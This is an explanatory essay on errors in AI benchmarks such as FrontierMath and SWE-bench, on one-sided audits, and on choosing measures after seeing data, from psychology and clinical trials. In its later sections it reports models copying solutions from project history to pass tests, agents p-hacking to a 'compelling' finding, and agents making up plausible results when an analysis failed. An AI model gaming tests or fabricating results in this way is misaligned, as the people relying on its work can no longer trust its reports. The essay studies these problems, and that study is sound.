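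Some changes to FrontierMath did not correct errors. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised the token budget tenfold because models were running out of tokens increasingly often. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports that GPT-5 at its medium setting scored 25% under the old budget and 29% under the new one. GPT-5 had run out of tokens on 3% of the problems, so the larger budget explains at most three of the four points unless the model also used its tokens differently. The old score partly measured how efficiently a model used tokens. Dropping that component redefines the metric, which is sensible if the metric is meant to measure mathematical ability.

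In the largest revision, on 12 June 2026, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. The old scores were too low, but the old rankings mostly hold, as they did with the new ImageNet test sets.

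Part of the rise in Tier 4 scores did not require models to solve more problems. Excluding the two public problems, the score covered 48 problems before the revision and 41 after it. A model that had solved 19, none of them among the seven removed, would go from 39.6% to 46.3% on the same answers. If nobody could state those seven problems precisely enough to check an answer, Tier 4 now measures performance on research-level problems that do have a checkable answer, a slight redefinition that probably no one would object to.

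An honest correction to this benchmark's answer key should raise every model's score, even though such a uniform rise may look suspicious. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) explain in *FrontierMath* that the answers are large numbers or complicated objects, with less than a 1% chance of a correct guess. When the key is wrong, a model with a sound derivation loses the point, while a model with a bad derivation almost never matches the wrong answer. It could match by making the same mistake as the problem's author, which is more likely than a lucky guess but still uncommon. Nearly all errors in the key therefore lower scores.

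Epoch AI's handling of the review also counts in its favour. In May, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Staff believed that most of the flags were valid, but promised new scores only after a thorough human review. Epoch AI therefore disclosed the fault a month before it published the corrected results. It also appears to have screened the whole benchmark rather than only the problems that one favoured model had failed. However, an AI reviewer detects a wrong answer key when its own answer differs, so it will tend to miss mistakes that it shares with the problem's author.

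Earlier checks had badly underestimated the errors. Besiroglu and colleagues reported that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. By October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that 7% of problems had originally contained errors, knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%, and used 10% as a conservative figure. The error rate eventually found was 42%, about four times the conservative figure. One likely reason is that these problems take specialists hours or days, so human reviewers rarely had time to solve one from scratch, and until recently models weren't good enough to detect the errors.

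The low estimate of errors affected what Epoch AI concluded about the models. In October it pooled every run it had and found that the models had together solved 57% of the private problems in Tiers 1–3 at least once. It guessed that unlimited runs would raise this to no more than 70%. Setting aside 10% for errors, it judged that about 20% of the problems were probably beyond the models of the time. If all the faulty problems found later had been impossible to pass, the highest possible score would have been roughly 58%, whatever the models' ability. Some of them were probably passable, but errors could still account for the entire 20% that Epoch AI had attributed to the models' limits.

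OpenAI's role complicates this. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 core problems. It can see every problem statement and all but 50 of the solutions. Epoch AI may test any model and publish the result, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and it has admitted that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about the arrangement.

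OpenAI's access to most of the answer key complicates revisions, because it can check its models' failed answers against the key and report any errors, while its rivals can't. If a benchmark's owner corrected it mainly in response to one developer's complaints, it would increasingly favour that developer's models, even if every complaint were justified. There is no sign that the 2026 corrections came about this way. All the models credited in January belonged to OpenAI, which might look suspicious, but the new grader covered all the earlier runs, and the much larger revision in June put a competitor on top.

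The 50 problems whose solutions were withheld offer only a weak check on whether access to the other solutions has helped OpenAI's models. For a model that solves about 40% of the problems, the difference between its scores on those 50 and on the rest has a standard error of nearly 8 percentage points, so an unfair advantage of less than about 15 points could go unnoticed.

### SWE-bench Verified

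Coding benchmarks also have the opposite weakness, because a test can pass code that is wrong. Each problem in SWE-bench comes from a fault that programmers reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to correct the fault. The grader then runs tests that the model never sees. The model has to pass all of them, including some that check that the fault is gone and others that check that nothing else broke. The projects' programmers wrote these tests to check their own fix and had no reason to allow for a different one.

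OpenAI had already repaired the benchmark once. Its engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the result as a more reliable test, and scores on it became standard in announcements of new models. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were causing the slowdown.

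OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that an older model, o3, had not reliably solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers judged 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) materially flawed.

In 49 of these, the tests were *narrow*, meaning they required the solution to be written in a particular way. One problem was to make pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of programs, read Python's type hints. The tests load a function called `get_annotation`, but the problem description doesn't mention that name. A correct solution that used another name would fail before the tests had checked anything.

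Another 26 had *wide* tests, which check for features that the problem never mentioned. One problem came from a change to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three bugs in the same function. The description given to the model mentions only one of them, a missing root at zero, but the tests check all three, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed. The last seven problems had other kinds of faults.

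The 59.4% is a share of the problems that o3 found hard, so it doesn't mean that most of SWE-bench Verified is flawed. The audit shows that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4%, are flawed, which is still well above the 5–10% that Epoch AI had estimated. If solving the flawed problems required inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%, and the best score was already within three points of that.

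Some models did have inside knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't call for, and in its written reasoning the model recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about the benchmark for up to 15 turns per problem. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem's wording, for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number.

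The two faults make each other worse. A narrow test fails competent programmers who don't know the expected name but passes a model that has memorised it, so near the top of the scale a higher score may reflect better recall of the answers. The ranking is therefore not fair just because all models face the same errors, since those errors lower scores less for models that have seen more of the answers.

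OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a successor. It could instead have deleted the 82 problems, as Epoch AI later deleted 12 from FrontierMath. San Joaquin and colleagues suggest partial repair for minor labelling errors, and retiring a subset or the whole benchmark when a substantial portion is flawed. By that standard, there is less reason to keep FrontierMath, with errors in 42% of its problems, than SWE-bench, with errors in 16%. But most of FrontierMath's problems are private, so corrected versions are still useful as tests. SWE-bench's problems and solutions are public, and correcting the tests cannot undo a model's exposure to them. San Joaquin and colleagues also think that removing leaked items can sometimes rescue a contaminated benchmark, but that requires knowing which items leaked, and all of SWE-bench's had been public for years.

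San Joaquin and colleagues observe that AI companies have little incentive to abandon a benchmark that makes their models look superior. By the same reasoning, a company has an incentive to abandon one on which it trails. OpenAI's evidence is specific enough to check without guessing at the company's motives, because anyone can open the pylint tests and look for the missing name.

### SWE-bench Pro

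The successor was SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI. It has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. The Center for AI Safety moved its public dashboard to SWE-bench Pro, and its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* described the benchmark as a clearer signal of advanced coding ability.

The blog post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* appeared within a day of OpenAI's recommendation. It reports an audit of 100 randomly chosen problems, with Claude doing much of the analysis. Many of the tests were too lenient. One task asks for a website to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address, so a program that still demanded one would pass. In another task, the tests require a wrong answer. The developers of the program flipt had accidentally made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and the benchmark's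 tests date from before they noticed, so a model that implements the operator correctly fails.

Datacurve, which produced a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, also criticized SWE-bench Pro. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that SWE-bench Pro's graders gave the wrong verdict in about a third of the trials Datacurve reviewed. Datacurve had a reason to look hard for faults because it had its own benchmark to promote.

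OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, on 8 July 2026. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. A researcher working with AI agents then judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while panels of five engineers, reviewing them separately, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and retracted its recommendation.

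This audit was fairer than the one in February because OpenAI also looked for successes that models hadn't earned. It added a category for low-coverage tests, which let incomplete work pass. These tests were the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent-assisted review. The audit probably still missed some faults, since the engineers reviewed only the tasks that the filter had flagged. Checking a few dozen of the other 445 tasks at random would have shown roughly how many broken ones the filter had missed.

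The published figures also imply that some of the best scores were undeserved. According to the engineers' figures, 24.7% of tasks are broken in ways that mostly penalise correct work, not counting the low-coverage cases. The agent-assisted figures put this at 23.3%. A model that failed all of these tasks and solved every other one would score between 75% and 77%. The best models had reached 80.3%, so they must have passed at least 26 tasks whose tests or instructions work against a correct solution, by guessing, remembering or looking up the unstated requirements.

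The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history.

An undeserved pass or failure doesn't show whether a model can solve a task. Suppose a model passes 80% of the tasks but copied half of those solutions from the history. Marking the copies wrong would cut its score to 40%, but it might have solved many of the same tasks without seeing the history. Rerunning the model with the history hidden would test its ability better than regrading the old run.

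The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* points out that OpenAI's retraction came in the same week as its release of GPT-5.6 Sol. Discrediting a benchmark while launching a model invites suspicion that the model did badly on it. But outsiders had been reporting the same faults since February, and OpenAI also had to admit that its own advice had been wrong.

### Auditing only the failures

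In February, OpenAI looked for errors only among problems that a model had trouble solving. Such a *one-sided audit* can badly distort a score even if every error it finds is real.

Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 coding problems, for a score of 80%. Its developer examines the 100 failures, finds that 60 had faulty tests, and drops those 60 problems. Nobody examines the passes, 40 of which were undeserved because the tests were too weak to detect that the code didn't work.

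| What the auditor does | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400/500 | 80.0% |
| Drops the 60 faulty failures | 400/440 | 90.9% |
| Also marks the 40 undeserved passes wrong | 360/440 | 81.8% |
| Drops the 40 undeserved passes instead | 360/400 | 90.0% |

The one-sided audit raises the score by 10.9 points, but checking the passes too removes 9.1 of those points. In general, if a benchmark has N problems and an auditor drops f faulty failures but leaves u undeserved passes in place, the score is too high by u/(N − f).

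The last row of the table shows that it also matters what the auditor does with undeserved passes after finding them. If the auditor has established that the code doesn't work, the model has failed a fair problem, and the right response is to mark the answer wrong and strengthen the test. Dropping the problem instead hides the failure and restores nearly all of the unearned gain. Dropping a problem makes sense only when it is so unclear that nobody can say what would count as solving it.

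Dropping the 60 faulty failures also requires assuming that the model would have done as well on them as on the other 440. If the auditor repaired the tests and re-marked the same code, the model might pass anywhere from none to all of the 60, so its score out of 500 would be between 80% and 92% before any correction to the passes.

A one-sided audit can also favour one model over another. Suppose a second model also passed 400 of the 500 problems, including 30 of the 60 that the auditor drops, perhaps because it guessed the expected names. Its score becomes 370 out of 440, or 84.1%, while the first model's is 90.9%, so two models that had tied are now almost seven points apart. Removing those 30 lucky passes may well be right, but nobody has checked the problems that the second model failed and the first one passed, where the first model's own lucky passes would be. The choice of which model's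 failures to check therefore influences the ranking, even if every check is honest.

An even-handed audit therefore has to select problems in a way that doesn't depend on the result. Reviewing every problem is the simplest way, and reviewing a random sample takes the least work. An auditor can also check every failure and a random sample of the passes, if the final calculation accounts for the different sampling rates. In the example, checking a random 100 of the 400 passes might turn up 10 undeserved ones. That would suggest about 40 in total, with a 95% interval of roughly 20 to 60, and put the corrected score between 77% and 86%. The range is wide, but it excludes the 90.9% that the developer would otherwise have announced.

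The reviewers should also apply the same standard of proof in both directions, which is easier if they don't know whether the model passed or which company made it. OpenAI partly did this in July by having its engineers judge each task from the description, the tests and the reference solution before they saw the pipeline's analysis. Finally, the auditor's decision about a problem has to apply to every model that attempted it.

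Auditors have good reason to start with the failures. Tests that reject correct work mostly show up as failures, so looking there finds them with the least work. OpenAI's engineers found flaws in 59% of the 138 problems they examined. If the other 362 problems were all sound, a random sample of the full 500 would have yielded about 16%. With six reviewers per problem, checking all 500 would have taken at least 3,000 reviews, compared with 828 for the 138. The passes are also irrelevant if the auditor only wants to know whether a benchmark's highest achievable score is below 100%, because a lenient test doesn't stop anyone from getting full marks.

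The reply succeeds for the question OpenAI was asking in February, which was why scores had stalled. OpenAI found a ceiling, and it did not publish a corrected score with the 82 problems removed. A developer who used the same audit to claim that its model's "true" score was ten points higher would need to check the passes first. That check is becoming easier. In July, OpenAI said that models can now inspect prompts, tests and solutions on a scale that used to be impractical, and it had just used them to screen all 731 tasks.

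## Choosing a measure after seeing the results

An auditor who checks only a model's failures lets the result decide where to look for errors. Results can influence bigger choices too, such as which benchmark a developer puts in the headline, or which of a drug's effects a trial report presents as the main one. Critics of late changes argue that a success on a measure chosen this way is weak evidence. Their argument has three premises:

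1. The people who choose the measure may let the data influence the choice.
2. When they do, a favourable result becomes more likely even if the claim is false.
3. Readers who see only the final measure cannot correct for this.

A result is weaker evidence if the measure was chosen after seeing the results than if it had been fixed beforehand. This is true even when the researchers were honest and the measure is a good one.

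### How extra choices produce false successes

Suppose a developer compares a new model with an old one on five independent measures, and the new model is no better on any of them. Each comparison has a 5% chance of wrongly showing an improvement, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. If the developer reports only the comparison that showed an improvement, readers will think the error rate was 5%.

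Picking the best of several measures also exaggerates the size of a gain. If the true gain is zero on each of five measures and each measured gain has a standard error of 2 points, the largest measured gain will average about 2.3 points. Benchmark tables without significance tests therefore have the same problem.

In practice, the error rate is usually below 23%, because five ways of scoring the same 500 answers tend to agree. If they always agreed, the error rate would stay at 5%.

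Psychologists call it *p-hacking* when a researcher adjusts an analysis until the p-value falls below 0.05. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect.) In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) measured how much four common choices increase false positives. They generated 15,000 random samples with no real effect, starting from 20 people in each group, and counted how often at least one of the available analyses was significant.

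| What the researcher may choose | False positives |
|---|---|
| Which of two related measures to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to adjust for gender | 11.7% |
| Whether to drop one of three experimental conditions | 12.6% |
| The first two choices together | 14.4% |
| The first three together | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

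A researcher with all four choices is more likely than not to find an effect that doesn't exist. Checking the data often also raises the risk of a false positive more than one might expect. Someone who starts with 10 people per group, retests after adding each person to each group, and stops at significance or at 50 people per group will get a false positive 22% of the time. An evaluator who keeps adding runs until one model scores higher is doing much the same thing.

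To illustrate the point, Simmons and colleagues ran a real experiment that produced an impossible result. Twenty students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or a control song. The Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger according to their birth dates, after an adjustment for their fathers' ages (p = 0.040). Everything in the write-up was true, but it left out the choices that had produced the result. In *False-Positive Citations* (2018), Simmons and colleagues recalled that researchers had thought such practices were wrong only in the way that jaywalking is wrong, but that their simulations had persuaded them it was more like robbing a bank.

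Researchers can easily make these choices in good faith, because there is often no standard answer. Simmons and colleagues found that the cutoffs for discarding reaction times as "too slow" ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds across roughly 30 articles from one journal. None of these cutoffs is clearly wrong, so a researcher can defend whichever one helps produce the desired result.

### One analysis is enough

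Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that the problem remains even when researchers truthfully say they never tried several analyses and picked the best. A researcher may run a single test, yet choose it because of how the data look. With different data, the same researcher would have run a different test, and it would have seemed just as natural. The *forking paths* are these alternative analyses, most of which nobody carries out.

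Suppose a developer sees that the new model's average score is up four points on coding and down one on mathematics, then runs a significance test on coding alone. If there is no real difference on either measure, and the two are independent and equally noisy, testing only the measure with the better average at the 5% level gives a false success 9.75% of the time. Running both tests and reporting the better result has the same rate, because the averages already showed which test would do better.

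One of Gelman and Loken's examples closely resembles removing faulty questions from a benchmark. Petersen and colleagues reported in 2013 that the relationship between men's upper-body strength and their views on redistributing wealth depended on their social class. In the American sample, this relationship was not significant on the questionnaire scale from the Danish study. They noticed that two of the scale's items correlated poorly with the others and described European-style intervention in markets, which might sound odd to Americans. After they removed the two items, the result became significant.

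Petersen and colleagues had a respectable reason for removing the items, and the shorter scale may well measure the construct better. If so, the change was a correction. But they might have kept the items if the full scale had given a significant result. The test's false positive rate may therefore be higher than the stated significance level, even if the shorter scale is a better measure, so its p-value can't be taken at face value.

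Gelman and Loken mention an argument for choosing a measure after seeing the results. Among several reasonable measures, the one that gives a significant result is more likely to be the least noisy, so a researcher may be right to prefer it. But it is a mistake to then use the same data, on that measure alone, as proof of the effect.

Researchers can also insist that they would have run the same analysis whatever the data showed. Beall and Tracy, who reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink, responded to criticism by saying that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis. Gelman and Loken believe them, but point out that the hypothesis did not specify a single analysis. A pattern in red alone or in pink alone would also have fitted it. Beall and Tracy compared days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days, while a similar study in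 the same journal that year compared days 7–14 with days 17–25. Each team could cite earlier work for its choice, and each found a significant result.

A p-value is a claim about data that might have occurred, so judging it requires considering the analyses a researcher would have run on data they never saw. Gelman and Loken concede that this is a strange way to reason, and it may seem unfair to criticise researchers on this basis. A researcher who dislikes it can stop relying on the p-value and simply describe the pattern as something found in the data. Gelman and Loken are sympathetic to that response, provided the researcher also stops claiming that chance would rarely produce such a result.

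This problem matters less when the effect is large. Gelman and Loken say that having many possible comparisons would not be a huge problem if real differences were large, samples were large and measurement error was small. Forking paths are a serious worry when a model leads by one point on a small benchmark, but they are a poor explanation for a 25-point lead that shows up on every reasonable measure.

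### When looking at the data does no harm

The second premise needs a qualification, because some choices depend on the data without favouring any result. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, state the condition exactly. Let p be the p-value from the chosen analysis. The correct p-value, allowing for the choice, is p × λ, where

λ = (chance of choosing this analysis when its p-value is p or lower) ÷ (overall chance of choosing it),

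with both chances calculated as if there were no real effect. If favourable results make the choice twice as likely, λ is 2, and a reported 0.03 is really 0.06. If the choice has nothing to do with how favourable the p-value is, λ is 1 and no correction is needed. In their worked example, someone chooses an analysis with probability 1 − p, and the error rate rises from 5% to 9.75%. This is the same figure as for the developer with two measures, and for the same reason: 1 − p is the chance that a second, independent analysis would look worse.

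Clinical trials provide a real case where λ should be close to 1. The EQUATOR Network's *10. Changes to trial protocol*, part of a guide to reporting trials, quotes a trial whose main outcome was originally death from any cause. During a masked analysis, the board monitoring the trial noticed that fewer patients were dying than expected, so the trial would be too small to give a clear answer. The steering committee then added a second main outcome, which combined deaths with hospital admissions for heart and circulatory disease. The data prompted this change, but the masking meant that the death rate didn't reveal which treatment was winning. (Two main outcomes still give two chances of a false success, unless the trial has to succeed on both or applies a stricter standard to each.)

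Reviewers who remove faulty benchmark questions without knowing which models got them right are in much the same position as that board.

### Outcome switching in medical studies

This shows that choosing a measure late can mislead. Medical research offers better evidence that people actually do it, because many studies have to register their *outcomes*, the things they will measure in patients, before they start. A study is judged mainly by its primary outcome. Outcome switching means reporting different outcomes from the registered ones without saying so.

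In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. For each trial, a researcher listed the outcomes in the pre-trial protocol, or in the public registry if no such protocol was available, and looked for each one in the published report. A second researcher checked the list, and a senior colleague repeated the work. A new outcome counted as correctly reported if the report identified it as new. The team then sent the journal a correction letter for every misreported trial.

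The reports correctly presented 74 of the 97 primary outcomes that the trials had specified (76%), but only 450 of the 818 secondary outcomes (55%). They also added 365 outcomes without identifying them as new, an average of 5.4 per trial. Of the 67 trials, 58 needed a letter, and the journals published 23 of those letters.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes reported correctly | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Letters published |
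|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 6.4 | 5 of 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 8.3 | 2 of 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 4.1 | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 8.0 | 16 of 20 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 2.9 | 0 of 20 |

The two journals with the best reporting published none of the letters, though five journals are too few to conclude much from that. *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish its letters. Only the *BMJ* issued a formal correction about outcomes, and it did so for one trial.

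Some of the journals' replies were weak. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, yet their trial reports included unplanned ones. The *New England Journal* also told reporters that COMPare had made six errors on one hepatitis trial, but Goldacre and colleagues rejected all six claims. On one, they say, the editors had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended. A blood test during treatment shows whether the drug suppresses the virus, while the same test after treatment shows whether the virus stays away, so swapping one for the other changes the estimand.

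The editors of *Annals* had a much better argument. In their experience, planned outcomes "can be suboptimal or wrong", and they called prespecification important but "not an altar at which to worship". Researchers do sometimes learn during a trial that they planned to measure the wrong thing, and it would be perverse to make them ignore this.

But the reporting rules already allow for it. CONSORT, first published in 1996, is a checklist of the minimum that a trial report should contain. The 2010 version, which COMPare used, lets researchers change outcomes after a trial starts as long as the report declares the changes and gives reasons. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025) updated the checklist, and its item on protocol changes explicitly covers unplanned outcomes and analyses. COMPare had complained about undeclared changes, so the editors were defending something it hadn't criticized.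 The reports identified only about 14% of their new outcomes as new. COMPare itself added two outcomes at the end of its study, and its paper reports this in one sentence, along with the reasons.

COMPare's counts don't show that anyone switched outcomes because of the results. Goldacre and colleagues chose not to judge motives, and a missing outcome might reflect carelessness or an editor's request. To support the first premise, we would want to know whether the switches tended to favour significant outcomes. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review that found eight studies of this question, in which switching favoured significant outcomes in half of the trials.

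The more recent *BMJ* study *Outcome switching in cohort studies of interventions* examined 124 studies that followed treated and untreated patients without assigning the treatment at random, all registered within a month of starting. In 60 of them (48%), the published primary outcomes differed from the registered ones, and only two included an explanation. Among 57 where the direction could be judged, the switch favoured statistical significance in 44 (77%), by promoting a significant outcome or demoting a non-significant one.

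The most likely explanation for the imbalance is that the results influenced many of the choices. Some of it may have an innocent explanation, because a better measure is more likely to detect a real effect, so switches would lean towards significance even if researchers switched only to better measures. But researchers who had that reason would presumably mention it, and almost none did.

The study also found that only 30 of the 124 had fully specified their primary outcomes by stating the variable, the method of analysis, the summary for each group and the time point. A researcher who registers "improvement in depression" can later choose among several scales and time points without visibly switching outcomes, so counts of switched outcomes miss some of this flexibility.

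### The Protzko retraction

People who know these dangers well can still run into them. In 2023, *Nature Human Behaviour* published a paper by Protzko and colleagues, several of them prominent advocates of preregistration. They reported that 86% of attempts to replicate a set of new findings in social and behavioural science had succeeded, and credited this to practices such as preregistration and large samples. The journal retracted the paper in 2024.

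*Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, a blog post by Jessica, a reviewer in the journal's investigation, quotes the retraction notice, which listed "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data" among the journal's concerns. The notice also said that the researchers had misstated what the project was designed to test and had not preregistered the analyses behind the claim in the paper's title, although the paper said they had. One of the critics whose challenge started the investigation said the project was originally meant to study the "decline effect", in which findings shrink as researchers repeat them.

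Jessica also found that the paper was inconsistent about the denominator. It sometimes used "original discoveries" to mean effects from early pilot studies and sometimes effects from the larger confirmatory studies that followed. The replication rate depends heavily on which meaning is used. If researchers pass only the most promising pilot results on to a confirmatory study and then count replications of the confirmed results, they should expect a high rate.

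The authors see it differently. They posted a statement after the retraction. According to comments under Jessica's post, they described an embarrassing mistake, contested at least some of the objections, and said the journal had invited them to revise and resubmit the paper. They also said they wanted to learn more about what had happened in the pilot phase. The critic disputes this account and says the editors had only left open the possibility of a new paper.

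Whether it was a mistake matters much more for judging the authors than for judging the 86%. If they chose the replication rate as the headline after seeing it, that weakens the figure as evidence by the same amount either way. The replications still took place, and the retraction doesn't show that the findings were false. A commenter on the post also fairly questioned the consistency of the retraction, since plenty of published papers have similar faults and journals hardly ever retract them.

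### Choices in AI research

AI researchers have even more choices. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, lists 31 that a researcher can make when running a behavioural experiment on language models, in seven groups: the model, the tools and memory around it, the prompt, the design of the experiment, the processing of responses, the analysis, and the reporting. Some of these choices, such as which outliers to exclude, are familiar from psychology, but others have no close equivalent there, such as whether to retry a failed response or how long the model may reason in each condition.

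The main difference from psychology is the cost of trying another version of an experiment. A psychologist has to recruit and pay more people, while an AI researcher can run another version in seconds for pennies. Standard benchmarks are also cheap to rerun, but their questions and scoring are fixed, so the researcher has less to choose.

To show the effect of this freedom, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to let an arbitrary number pull one's estimates towards it. The test combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, giving 2,430 versions. On an index where zero means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ran from below zero to above 1. A researcher could pick versions that show human-like anchoring, none,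 or the reverse. Even agreement among three models would be weak evidence, since the researcher could choose from 84 possible trios.

Some of that spread reflects real differences. One model may be more prone to anchoring than another, and a question may affect the result because the model already knows the answer. Different versions of the experiment can also have different estimands, so their results can differ and still be correct. But the test does show that a general claim about "language models" could rest on a very unrepresentative selection.

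Researchers also use language models to take measurements, for instance by having one classify thousands of texts. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, studied how much a researcher could sway such measurements. They used two tasks with no effect to find. In one, models judged whether each of 100 scientific peer reviews was written by AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so presumably none were. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. Nobody had tried to change these people's diets, and the second day was lower about half the time.

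Thomas and colleagues ran 20 models on both tasks in 11 configurations, which varied the prompt, the randomness of the output, and whether the model judged items singly or in batches of ten. They counted a combination of model and configuration as a "hack" if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. They found 23 such combinations for the reviews and 44 for the diaries.

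The most striking result came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which labelled none of the reviews as AI-written under any of the eight configurations when it judged them one at a time, but labelled 13 with the plain prompt in batches of ten. A researcher could have reported that 13% of reviews in 2020 came from AI, and anyone who reran the published prompt on the same model would probably have got a similar figure.

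The evidence from the diaries is much weaker. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that with 100 pairs, a result must reach 59% to be statistically significant, and only two of the 184 usable results did. A fair coin would land heads at least 53 times in 100 tosses about 31% of the time, while the models reached 53% less often, in 24% of cases. The diary results vary enough for someone to pick a favorable one, but with a sample this small, p-hacking in the strict sense would nearly always have failed.

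On the next model released, 17 of the 23 hacks for the reviews and 32 of the 44 for the diaries also disappeared. Thomas and colleagues therefore propose committing to a configuration before the model that will run it exists. The diary figure is roughly what coin tosses would give, since a second set of 100 tosses would produce fewer than 53 heads about 69% of the time. Chance is a less natural explanation for the reviews, where the disappearing hacks suggest that the configurations had relied on quirks of particular models.

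AI agents can now make these choices without a researcher's help. Gunsilius and colleagues gave four leading coding agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero, and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% (Claude Opus 5.5) and 98% of the time, with GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. A test chosen in advance and reported honestly would have given a significant result 5% of the time.

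The prompt encouraged this, and agents behave better on narrower tasks. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Claude Code and Codex had to reproduce published results. When the prompt encouraged them to search for the specification closest to the original result, Claude Code's accuracy barely changed (93.4% to 94.1%), and Codex's rose from 62.1% to 74.1%. Reproducing a known analysis leaves fewer choices than finding something compelling, which may explain why the agents behaved better here. But when an analysis could not be completed, the agents given this prompt made up plausible results using numbers from the published paper, although they had correctly reported the problem without it.

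### Whether readers can correct for the choice

If readers know everything a researcher tried, they can often make a rough correction themselves. For five measures, the simplest method is to require each p-value to be below 0.01 instead of 0.05, which keeps the overall chance of a false success just under 5%. This is one reason Simmons and colleagues want researchers to list every variable they collected and report the results with and without the observations they excluded.

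Readers usually know much less. In COMPare, only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol from before the trial began. Comparing the documents took COMPare's trained researchers one to seven hours per trial, though the *New England Journal of Medicine* suggested that interested readers could do it themselves. Forking paths are even harder to check, because an analysis that nobody ran leaves no record. Vaccaro points out that others can use published code to repeat the final analysis, but can't learn from it which prompts and models the researcher tried and abandoned.

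AI agents are a partial exception to the third premise because they can be reset, whereas a human researcher can't be made to forget the data and start again. Gunsilius and colleagues take the code for the analysis that an agent chose and run it on many random subsamples of the data. They sort the subsamples into two groups by whether the p-value is at least as favourable as the reported one. Then they give the agent fresh subsamples from each group, with the original prompt and no memory of the first run, and count how often it chooses the same analysis.

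Suppose the reported p-value is 0.03, and the agent chooses the same analysis on 60% of the favourable subsamples and 30% of the others. Overall, it chooses that analysis 30.9% of the time (0.03 × 60% + 0.97 × 30%). λ is therefore 60 ÷ 30.9, or about 1.94, and the corrected p-value is 0.03 × 1.94, or 0.058, which is no longer significant. In simulations, the method reduced the false positive rate to nearly 5%.

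This works better than asking the agents. GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search on a dataset about immigration and support for welfare, but it was 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant. Some agents corrected their p-values for the number of analyses they had considered, but this didn't fix the error rate, because the data had also influenced which analyses they considered. On another dataset, Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis, so it would be wrong to discount every agent's results by the same amount.

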